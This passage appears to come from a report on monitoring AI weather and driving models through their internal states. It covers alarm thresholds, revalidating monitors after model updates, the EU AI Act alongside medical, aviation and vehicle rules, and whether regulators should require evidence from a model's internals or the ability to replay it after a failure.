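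Operators have to choose the response to an alarm before they set its threshold, because the response determines whether a 1% chance of being right is good enough. Acting on such an alarm makes sense only if an unhandled fault does more than about a hundred times as much harm as a needless response. At four forecasts a day, the alarm would misfire about once every 25 days, and having a forecaster look at the IFS each time would take little effort. At the same rate, a driving planner that makes ten decisions a second would have 360 false alarms an hour, and braking at each would be dangerous.

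Finally, developers have to revalidate the monitor after every update, because retraining can change the direction in which a model stores a quantity, and a probe fitted to the old version may then measure something else. ECMWF put three versions of AIFS Single into service in less than 15 months. New inputs can also require revalidation, even if the model and the monitor stay the same, as the change to the IFS analysis shows.

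### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets the broadest requirements, which apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its expected accuracy and, where applicable, what it can provide to help explain its output. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system, disregard its output and stop it. Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

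None of these articles requires anyone to examine hidden states. But when an outside body has to assess a system under Annex VII of the Act, it can obtain the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

As adopted in 2024, Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act apply directly to only some systems in this field, including AI in medical devices that need outside assessment and AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. Weather forecasting is not on the list of high-risk uses. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the requirements to later rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws.

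The 2024 text sets a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers need to check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

The table compares the Act with three sets of sector rules. The aviation guidance, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is not binding.

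| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Medical Device Regulation, applied since May 2021 | EASA guidance on machine learning, March 2024 | UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of outputs | Enough for users to interpret them | No specific duty | Yes, suited to developers and users | No, only the system's status |
| Testing | Yes | Yes, including clinical evaluation | Yes | Yes, on tracks and roads |
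| Logging | Yes | No general duty to log each use | Yes | Yes, including takeover requests |
| Human intervention | Yes | Depends on the device's risks | Yes, depending on the level of automation | Yes, the driver can take over |
| Access to internals | Model and parameters, as a last resort | Design documents | Documents on the model and its training | Safety documents |

Aviation shows why neural networks are hard to regulate. The usual standard for aircraft software requires developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a network. EASA's guidance therefore puts more emphasis on the training data, the training process and the conditions in which the system may operate.

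Medical regulators have done the most to address updates. Under final guidance from December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for changes to an AI device before the manufacturer makes them. The plan has to specify the changes, the tests each one must pass and the likely effect on safety. A similar plan could require revalidation of an internal monitor, although the guidance doesn't call for such a monitor.

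### Should regulators require internal evidence?

The best argument for requiring internal inspection is that output tests have too few cases of the situations that matter most. With 28 examples of extreme heat, no score can establish how an ensemble will behave in the next unprecedented heatwave. Two models can also have similar scores and fail in different ways. Motzkus and Bernhard looked inside the driving planner iPad and found that it apparently made no use of its rear camera, which a benchmark score would not reveal. But a developer could also find that fault by blanking out the camera image and checking whether the planned path changed.

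One argument against requiring developers to submit evidence from a model's internals is that the methods are not yet reliable enough to use as legal evidence. The features they find change with the random seed, and they can find convincing features even in untrained networks. A developer could train several dictionaries and submit the most reassuring one. Regulators would also have to judge explanations that specialists still dispute.

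Requiring the internals to resemble known physics could even favour worse models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied the butterfly effect, the extremely fast growth of very small disturbances in the real atmosphere and in physics-based models. AI weather models generally lack it. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time came closest to the physical behaviour, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that advances 24 hours at a time and lacks the effect. The researchers suggest that the more accurate models learn how small-scale motions affect large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small-scale motions.

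On the present evidence, it makes more sense to require that investigators be able to examine a model after a failure than to require a continuous internal monitor. If the operator keeps the inputs, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used, an investigator can rerun the model to recover its hidden states, then apply whatever methods have become reliable by then. This takes much less storage than keeping the hidden states themselves. For a ten-day GraphCast forecast, the hidden states after each of its 16 message-passing layers total about 13 billion numbers, or 27 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the two weather maps it starts from take up less than one gigabyte.
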